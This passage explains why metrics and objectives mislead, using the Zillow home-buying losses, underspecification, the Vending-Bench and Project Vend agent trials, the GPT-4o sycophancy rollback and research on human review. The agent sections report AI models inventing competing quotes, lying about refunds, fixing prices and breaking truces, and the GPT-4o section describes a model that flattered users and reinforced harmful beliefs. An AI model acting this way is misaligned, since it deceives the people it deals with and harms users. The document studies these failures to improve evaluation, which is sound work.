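Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. $\Phi(b/\sigma)$ is also the share of owners who sell.

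| | Offers at the estimate | Offers raised by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who sell, out of 100 | 50 | 65.5 |
| Average overpayment per home bought | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Total overpayment, in average home values | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Purchases rise by 31%, but total overpayment rises by 58% because the company also pays 2 points more for the 50 homes it would have bought anyway. The average overpayment rises by only 0.8 points, which may make the growth look cheap. Spread over the 15.5 additional homes, the extra cost is about 7.4% of each one's value. If the company can earn 4.5% of a home's value from repairs and related services, the higher offers turn a profit of 0.5% per home into a loss of 0.3%.

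If the company cuts every offer by 5 points, it loses 68% of its purchases and still overpays by 2.6% on the rest, since only owners of badly overvalued homes accept. To solve the problem, it has to value homes more accurately or find owners who will take less for a quick sale. For instance, if every owner would accept 3% below the true value, the company would overpay by 2.3% with its original offers.

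The example assumes that owners know the true value exactly, but the company would still overpay by 2.8% if owners' estimates had errors as large as the company's and independent of them.

To detect the winner's curse, the company can pay independent appraisers to value a random sample of homes, including ones whose owners refused its offer. It then needs to calculate the average error separately for accepted and refused offers, because combining them will hide the fault however many homes are sampled.

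### Bad forecasts or a push for growth

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, explained that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". In its third-quarter results, Zillow Group (2021) attributed the $304 million write-down to having bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy.

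That prediction was wrong in the opposite direction, as Zillow Group later reported smaller inventory losses than it had expected. The annual total leaves only about $104 million of write-downs for the other three quarters combined. The company could not forecast its losses well even a few weeks ahead, which supports its explanation. However, a company that has just surprised investors with bad news also has a reason to make its next forecast pessimistic.

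The competing explanation is that Zillow expanded too hastily. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal report by Parker and Putzier (2021), describes an internal push called Project Ketchup to buy more homes and catch up with Opendoor, a larger rival. According to the report, Zillow offered more than its algorithm and analysts had suggested and restricted its pricing experts' ability to question the algorithm. The report relies on people familiar with the business, so its figures are less reliable than those in the filings, but the filings would be unlikely to reveal such decisions.

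Opendoor also bought thousands of homes in the same quarter without a comparable write-down, which suggests that an unpredictable market was not the whole cause. But it lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, when the housing market weakened, so it may have run into the same risk a year later.

The invented example shows why total purchases and losses cannot settle the dispute. Purchases rise by 31% and the company overpays by 4.8% whether the market cools and the model overestimates every price by 2 points, or managers deliberately add 2 points to accurate valuations. To separate the two causes, an investigator would need the model's valuation, the offer and the resale price for each home. The gap between valuation and offer comes from the managers' decisions, while the gap between valuation and resale price comes from the model and from which owners accepted.

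The explanations are also compatible. Barton said that "continuing to scale" the business would make its earnings and balance sheet too volatile, conceding that volume made the forecasting problem worse. Bad forecasts affected the loss on each home, and the push for growth multiplied that loss across more homes. Under either explanation, a company that slowed its buying until it had resold more of its recent purchases would have lost less. Growing so fast therefore looks like a mistake even if Zillow was right about how hard prices were to predict.

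### Conditions unlike the past

Developers usually test a model on a random sample of past records held out from training. These records come from the same months and places as the training data, so the test gives little evidence of how the model will perform in a market that has changed.

A stricter test splits the records by time. The developers train the model on sales up to a given date, forecast the following six months, and repeat this for many dates, including the sharpest downturns on record. They can also test new locations by leaving out whole cities. If the error is 3% on a random sample but 8% after a downturn, the company should set its offers and cash reserves with the 8% in mind.

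The company may not learn a house's resale price until six months after buying it, so it also needs a check that doesn't wait for outcomes. It could train a second model to distinguish last month's homes from those in the training data. If that model does much better than guessing, the inputs have changed. This check cannot show whether the change affects valuations, and it misses cases where similar houses start to sell for less.

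### Groups hidden by an average

Zillow's annual report gives a median Zestimate error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviations would be about 3.9% and 10.8%. Owners who ask a company for an offer often have not listed their homes, so the larger figure usually applies, although an inspection should reduce the error.

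A small group of cases on which a model fails can do far more damage than its size suggests. Suppose a model used to buy homes is off by an average of 2% on 95% of them, too high as often as too low, but overvalues the other 5% by 20% because it doesn't recognise flood risk. Its average error is still only 2.9%. If owners sell only when the offer is too high, half of the ordinary owners sell, but all the owners of flood-prone homes do. Flood-prone homes then make up almost 10% of purchases and more than half of the total overpayment.

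The basic test is to calculate the error separately for each group on the list of people and effects that the objective might neglect. Testers should also look for groups missing from the list by checking what the cases with the largest errors have in common. They then need to confirm any pattern on new data, because a search through hundreds of possible groups will find some that look bad by chance. The choice of measure also matters, because the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the hospital algorithm was visible when they compared patients' health but not when they compared the accuracy of its cost predictions.

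### Decisions that change the next data

When a company buys a house, the sale is recorded, and the model may later use its price to value the house next door. Suppose the company with the raised offers buys 10% of the homes sold in an area and overpays by 4.8%. If the model treats recorded prices as accurate, its valuations there rise by about 0.5%. The higher valuations cause further overpayment, but the added error quickly levels off at about half a point. If the company buys half of the homes, the added error grows to about 3.3 points.

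This probably mattered little for Zillow as a whole. Its annual report mentions 6.1 million sales of existing homes a year in the United States, so its purchases in the third quarter of 2021 were about 0.6% of national sales that quarter. The share would have been larger in the cities where it bought most heavily.

The test is to retrain the model without the sales the company itself created and compare the new valuations with the original ones. A large difference in an area where the company buys heavily suggests the model is partly being trained on its own errors.

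Missing data can be just as harmful as distorted data. If the model undervalues a certain kind of house, the owners refuse its offers, and the company never gets a resale price that would reveal the error. Raising a small random share of offers would let the company buy some of these houses. It should expect to lose a little money on these purchases in exchange for learning where its model is wrong.

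### Rare losses and shared losses

A good average result is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. If a system has made $n$ independent decisions without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For example, if each decision earns \$1 and a failure costs \$1,000, then after 1,000 decisions without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. Failures would then cost an average of \$3 per decision, three times what each decision earns.

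Waiting for a rare event to occur in ordinary trials is often impractical, so testers have to create it, for example by simulating a supplier who never delivers. This shows how much damage a failure would do, but not how often it would happen.

Thousands of decisions can also go wrong together. If valuation errors were independent with a standard deviation of 5%, the average error over 9,680 homes would have a standard deviation of only 0.05%. But if the whole market falls 3% short of the forecast, the average is wrong by 3% no matter how many homes the company buys. The company can test for this by applying one bad assumption to everything it owns at once. A 5% drop in the price of the homes that Zillow offered to investors for $2.8 billion would mean a loss of $140 million.

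### Models that tie on the test

A test score may also fail to distinguish a sound model from a fragile one. Suppose house prices rose by 1% a month throughout the data period. One model predicts that last month's growth rate will continue for six months, and another always predicts a rise of 6% over six months. Ignoring compounding, they make identical forecasts and get identical scores, so the data cannot show which to choose. If growth then slows to 0.3% a month, the first model predicts a rise of 1.8% and the second still predicts 6%.

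D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use. In one experiment, they trained copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted ones, such as pixelated images. Models trained to detect disease in photographs of the retina also varied more in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

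A team can look for failures its objective does not register by training several versions of its model and comparing their answers on the cases it expects in use. Where versions with the same score disagree, the data do not determine the answer, and the one the team gets depends on chance. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method that trains versions to fit the existing data but disagree as much as possible on new, unlabelled examples, then uses a few new labels to choose between them.

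If all the versions agree, they may still be wrong in the same way, since they learned from the same data.

### Language-model agents in charge of a business

Since 2025, researchers have put language models in charge of small businesses, where a model makes hundreds of connected decisions. In the first version of Vending-Bench, a simulation by the evaluation company Andon Labs, a model starts with \$500 and runs a vending machine that costs \$2 a day. It orders stock by email, sets prices and arranges for someone to refill the machine. Its score is the value of its cash and stock at the end.

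In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) ran each model five times. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, \$2,218, compared with \$844 for a person who tried the task once. Its worst run ended with \$476 and no sales. In its shortest run, the model treated an undelivered order as delivered, failed to restock the machine, announced that the business was closing and then tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee.

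These models are now old, but the statistical problem remains. A failure that occurs in one run in ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs, and five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports that the headline score of the newer Vending-Bench 2 is also an average of five runs, each covering a simulated year.

The final balance also does not show how the agent earned its money. In July 2026, Andon Labs reported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run competing vending machines. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 paid customers \$8.54 in refunds across six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid \$655 and still won. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces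 with other agents, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The omission also affects comparisons between successive models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its recent predecessors but earned much less. It still fixed prices with competitors, but less often, and Andon Labs found none of the lies about refunds that it had seen from earlier models. However, Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did. A company that chose between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 by their balances would have picked the less honest model. The improvement in behaviour did not carry over to the next model, Claude Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

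These results do not show how the models would treat real customers. The instructions told them to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance, and Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation. But when Opus 4.8 refused to break the rules, it usually cited possible penalties in its written reasoning, not ethics, which is a poor sign for any business where penalties are weak. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, notes that Anthropic's own tests had found Opus 5 less deceptive than its other recent models. A model can do well in one test of honesty and badly in another, so testers need to check how it behaves in a setting close to its intended use.

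*AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, starts from the premise that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It describes other evaluations that trace gains and losses to particular actions. For a vending business, this means checking which suppliers the agent paid, which complaints it ignored and what it promised competitors.

Real shops expose failures that a simulation's designers may not think to include. According to an account quoted by Willison (2026), an AI agent that Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When staff objected, the agent suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded.

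Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested an agent on customers who were trying to exploit it. Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reports that in the first phase, Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss, told customers to pay into a nonexistent account, and resumed giving discounts within days of agreeing to stop.

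The second phase used newer models, better tools and a required check of prices and delivery times before each quote. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to limit discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the full price of an item. Someone monitoring only discounts would have judged the second agent a success.

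The manager was also a poor independent check, because it ran on the same model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When an engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, both agents were ready to sign. A staff member then pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

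That fault could not have shown up in profits before the contract was signed. Anthropic's staff found it and many others by testing the agents with odd requests and tricks. During a vote on what to name the AI chief executive, for example, one person claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had chosen the same name. Claudius believed this, then confused the naming vote with an election and announced that a staff member was the new chief executive. After some months the staff lost interest and found fewer problems. To keep the search going, Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who found new ways to get things for free.

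## Weighing reviewers' doubts against good metrics: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

When a system's metrics look good but people who try it have doubts, someone has to decide which to believe. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but users in an A/B test liked it, and the company released it. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

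### How the training changed

OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains updates. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning then optimises it against several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The objective function combines these signals, so its effect depends on the weight each one gets.

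The April update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but such changes can favour flattery when combined. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the primary signal, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4 points. The flattering answer is still 0.6 points behind with any one change and 0.2 behind with any two. With all three it is 0.2 ahead, so training begins to favour flattery, although testing each change separately would have revealed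 no problem.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects, as an outsider, that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then overoptimised against it, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, someone who asks whether their business plan is brilliant would find it hard to mark down a "yes".

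The instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation may have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports a hacker's claim that they included a direction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI changed the instructions before withdrawing the model but later wrote that they affect answers less than training does.

### The reviews and the launch

OpenAI checked the update in four main ways:

| Review | What it covered | Result |
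|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

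None of these tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI had not yet added their work to its launch process.

The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. An independent check would have measured something else, such as whether the model still corrected users who were wrong.

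According to OpenAI, the expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company had to decide whether these subjective doubts alone justified holding back an update with good results. It launched the update because the users who tried the model had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

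### The version called HH

A later New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds details that OpenAI left out. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and chose the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared these in A/B tests, and the clear winner was a version that staff called HH.

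Several of the most important details come from unnamed employees. Four said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. One member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much. Three employees said Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

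This last detail is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. Whether testers specifically identified sycophancy matters because a complaint about flattery suggests a test that staff could run before the launch, while a complaint that the model "feels off" gives a manager little to investigate. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on one.

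Training had already rewarded user approval. If the employees are right about the A/B tests, OpenAI then selected for approval again by choosing HH, the candidate that users liked best.

The return rate did not help either, although Bing's analysts had adopted it to avoid rewarding bad search results. People return to a search engine mainly because it finds things for them, but they may return to a chatbot because it praises them. An early rise in returns is therefore an unreliable surrogate for a chatbot's long-term value, since it cannot show whether users came back for useful answers or for praise.

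OpenAI already had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, but a team that judged ChatGPT by its return rate would count these users as successes either way.

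The rollback also left part of the problem in place. OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain harm that continued through the spring and summer.

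### Three separate faults

The reward favoured agreement, no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had no settled rule for conflicts between metrics and judgement. These problems needed separate fixes. OpenAI could not have told whether a better reward worked without a test for sycophancy. Even with that test, if it had no rule, it would have faced the same argument the next time testers disliked something it did not measure.

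Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Those checks were probably the last chance to prevent the release, but holding HH back would not have changed the reward for training its successor.

Some people suspected that the update was a deliberate attempt to keep users hooked. Lambert disagrees and calls it a simple error in training and evaluation. People who train model behaviour at several leading companies had told him that they were not considering retention at all. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. Both accounts can be true, because a company that chooses between candidate models partly by how often people come back will tend to get a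 model that retains users, even if nobody trains it to.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

OpenAI promised changes that address all three faults. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the post-mortem, it added that it would build sycophancy tests into its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It also planned an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback.

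OpenAI later changed the reward. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common from GPT-5's fast model than from GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

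These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure a behaviour it had trained the models to reduce. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the test scores, the models may partly have learned to avoid the forms of flattery that the grader detects.

OpenAI was already testing for sycophancy when it made GPT-5 warmer, after complaints that the model was too formal. In the announcement, quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said its internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. It updated the model again in October 2025 after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that this update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour.

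Outside evidence was also favourable by late 2026. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026, describes two independent studies. One, involving the City University of New York and King's College London, found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The other, by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o.

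Together, the results make it likely that the newer models are less sycophantic. They provide little evidence about the launch process, because a company can train a better model and still overrule its testers.

Commercial pressure has continued. In October 2025, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", as Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. They write that he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. According to passages of the article quoted in ziyunli's note, some staff had warned before the April update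 that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

Courts and regulators are still examining the case. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT's agreeable design leads it to reinforce dangerous beliefs. No court has found these allegations to be true, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

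### What a reviewer's flag is worth

OpenAI's new policy allows reviewers' doubts to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, but it doesn't specify how strong those doubts must be. The right threshold depends on how often launches are harmful, how well reviewers recognise the harmful ones, and how bad each kind of mistake is.

Suppose that 5% of launches that pass all their tests are harmful. Reviewers flag 60% of the harmful launches and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 launches:

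| | Harmful | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A flagged launch is harmful with probability 30/125, or 24%. Because about three in four flags are false alarms, a manager who looked only at that record might conclude that the reviewers were too nervous.

Suppose a needless delay causes a loss of 1 unit and a harmful launch causes a loss of 10. For simplicity, assume that holding a harmful launch prevents the whole loss and adds none of its own. Releasing a flagged launch then has an expected loss of $0.24 \times 10 = 2.4$, while holding it has an expected loss of $0.76 \times 1 = 0.76$. Holding is clearly better, even though it will usually be unnecessary.

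Over all 1,000 launches, releasing everything leads to a loss of 500 units, and holding everything leads to a loss of 950. Holding only the flagged launches reduces the loss to 295, with 200 from harmful launches that nobody flagged and 95 from needless delays.

In general, let $r$ be the share of launches that are harmful, $h$ and $f$ the shares of harmful and sound launches that reviewers flag, and $k$ the cost of harm divided by the cost of a needless delay. Holding a flagged launch is right if

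$$k \times \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{h}{f} > 1.$$

With these reviewers, if 5% of launches are harmful, holding a launch is right whenever a harmful launch is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a needless delay. If a harmful launch is ten times as bad, holding is right as long as at least 1.7% of launches are harmful.

The 5% already accounts for the good metrics, because it covers only launches that passed their tests. A manager who dismisses a flag because the A/B test went well is therefore counting the same evidence twice. An exceptionally good result would be new evidence, but it is reassuring only if sound launches produce such results more often than harmful ones do. When the harm is flattery, harmful launches may produce them more often. If 40% of harmful launches and 20% of sound ones got outstanding ratings, and ratings were otherwise unrelated to flags, an outstanding rating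 would raise the chance that a flagged launch was harmful from 24% to 39%.

### Worse reviewers

The conclusion changes if reviewers are less able to tell harmful launches from sound ones. The costs below are for 1,000 launches and compare with 500 for releasing everything:

| Harmful launches flagged | Sound launches flagged | Chance that a flagged launch is harmful | Cost of holding all flagged launches | Better response to a flag |
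|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 24% | 295 | Hold |
| 30% | 10% | 14% | 445 | Hold |
| 60% | 30% | 9.5% | 485 | Hold, barely |
| 30% | 20% | 7.3% | 540 | Release |
| 60% | 40% | 7.3% | 580 | Release |
| 10% | 1% | 34% | 460 | Hold |

The break-even chance of harm is 1 in 11, or 9.1%. Reviewers' objections raise the chance of harm to that level only if they object to harmful launches at least 1.9 times as often as to sound ones. Reviewers who object to 60% of harmful launches and 40% of sound ones have a ratio of only 1.5, so following their advice would lead to worse results on average than ignoring it.

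The reviewers in the last row rarely flag a launch. Their flags are the most reliable in the table, but these reviewers save only 40 units because they leave 90% of the harmful launches unflagged. A company that often overrules its testers could end up with reviewers like these if the testers stop mentioning doubts they cannot prove.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which row best describes its testers. The case is famous because they were right, and false alarms about earlier updates would have gone unnoticed. Lambert notes that models often seem odd before release and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. If OpenAI's testers had objected to most of its updates, their doubts about HH would have been weak evidence of a problem, even though the launch turned out badly.

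The consequences are easier to judge. OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update, so it would have lost little from a short delay, while a mistake would affect a service that 500 million people used each week. A harmful update would probably have been well over 3.2 times as bad as a delay. Unless the testers were much less discerning than those in the first row, OpenAI should have held the update.

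OpenAI could also have used the delay to investigate. Suppose that checking a flagged launch for the suspected fault takes a fifth as long as the usual delay, catches 90% of harmful launches and wrongly stops 5% of sound ones. Checking every flagged launch would reduce the total loss from 295 to about 254. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 20 harmful launches that no reviewer flagged, which would therefore go unchecked.

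To replace these invented numbers with real ones, a team has to record its reviewers' doubts before every launch, including the launches that go well. Even then, the record grows slowly. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that rate, if 5% of launches were harmful, it would see one harmful launch every four years on average. It could learn faster by giving testers a mix of sound and deliberately flawed versions, without telling them which is which, and counting how many of each they flag.

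## Organising human review of objectives and assumptions

OpenAI's testers tried the GPT-4o update after the company had trained it on users' thumbs-up ratings. They could object to the result, but questioning the use of those ratings as a reward would have required an earlier review. Laws on human oversight also mostly bring people in late, to approve or overrule a system's individual decisions.

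### Why checking decisions cannot replace checking the objective

Reviewing the objective means asking whether the organisation really wants what the system scores highly, which is a different question from whether the system got a single case right. In the hospital study, doctors' reviews of individual patients barely changed who joined the care programme, while predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

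Some harms also can't be seen in a single case. Suppose a new ranking lowers the share of users who come back next month from 50% to 49%. On a service with 10 million users, 100,000 fewer people would return, but a reviewer could read hundreds of results pages without noticing anything wrong. An experiment would need about 40,000 users on each version to detect the drop reliably.

Reviewers also need a standard other than the system's own objective. If they judge by that objective, they will approve the decisions it gets wrong.

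Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, considers judges who see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. The score leaves out factors that judges have to weigh, and policymakers expect judges to account for them. Green doubts that they can, because people give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises. He argues that if an algorithm ignores essential criteria, the agency should change it, or stop using it if it can't be changed.

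Checking single decisions is still useful when the reviewer knows something that isn't in the data, such as that a house has a flooded basement. A record of these corrections also helps whoever reviews the objective, because if staff keep overruling a system for the same reason, the objective should probably account for it.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. It can cause errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice.

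Researchers often measure the second kind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes counting cases in which someone first judges correctly, then switches to the system's wrong answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar measure to compare people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, and the rate was below 10% in both groups. That experiment did not cover omissions, which are the greater danger when an objective is incomplete because no metric shows the harm.

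The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A review form that takes one click to approve and a page of writing to reject will probably also discourage corrections.

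Evidence from police and courts is more mixed. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule risk scores, but typically to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. Frequent overruling is therefore poor evidence that a review works. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

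The main reply is that many experiments used people with little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker in the three that gave experts tasks resembling their own work. All four studies that found no automation bias also gave experts such tasks. The set of studies is small, and expertise and motivation varied together, but the results are a reason to choose reviewers who know the work and care how it turns out.

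### Adding a person to an accurate system

A careful reviewer can still make a good system worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks with the same experimental design illustrate the difference:

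| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When people overruled the AI in the hotel task, they introduced more errors than they corrected. For example, if they had overruled it on 20 of every 100 reviews, they would have corrected 8 mistakes and introduced 12.

Reviewing single decisions takes more skill as systems become more accurate. When there are two possible answers and the AI is right 73% of the time, overruling it helps only if people are at least 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they must be at least 19 times as likely.

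Generative AI has not changed the general pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The combinations beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of the better of the two. Results were better when people and the AI did different parts of a task and when the AI explained itself, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory, and they themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

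These experiments have limited bearing on the review of objectives because the researchers had already decided what counted as good performance. The experiments tested whether people helped a system reach a given objective, but could not test whether people would notice that the objective was wrong. A nurse may predict patients' costs much less accurately than an algorithm and still know that cost is different from illness.

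### How well experts predict what will help

People who run A/B tests have reason to distrust expert opinion. Only about a third of Microsoft's ideas improved their target metric, and Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) report in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that 80% to 90% of ideas failed in search engines. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that one third of Microsoft's ideas had a significant negative effect.

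Experts also miss good ideas. Bing staff gave a low rating to a proposed change to advertisement titles that took only days to code and went on to earn over $100 million a year.

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests to pick the winners of 50 real tests from screenshots. The original page had beaten the changed page in half of the tests. The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and their confident answers were no more accurate. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right.

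The vote did not help because the practitioners made the same mistakes. If $n$ reviewers' answers have a correlation of $\rho$, their effective number of independent opinions is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ was 0.54, so 15 practitioners were worth about 1.8 independent ones.

Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells AI reviews of web pages and so benefits if human experts look weak. Fifty tests also leave a wide margin of error, and screenshots contain much less information than a product team has. But an older survey that Dooskin cites had a similar result. More than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight tests, with a prize for getting six right. They got an average of 2.3 right, and nobody won the prize.

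These practitioners were predicting which page would do better on a metric. Someone can be bad at that and still recognise what the metric leaves out. The results therefore support using experiments to measure how a change affects the metric and people to judge how much the metric matters, though they do not show that people judge this well.

### AI models as reviewers

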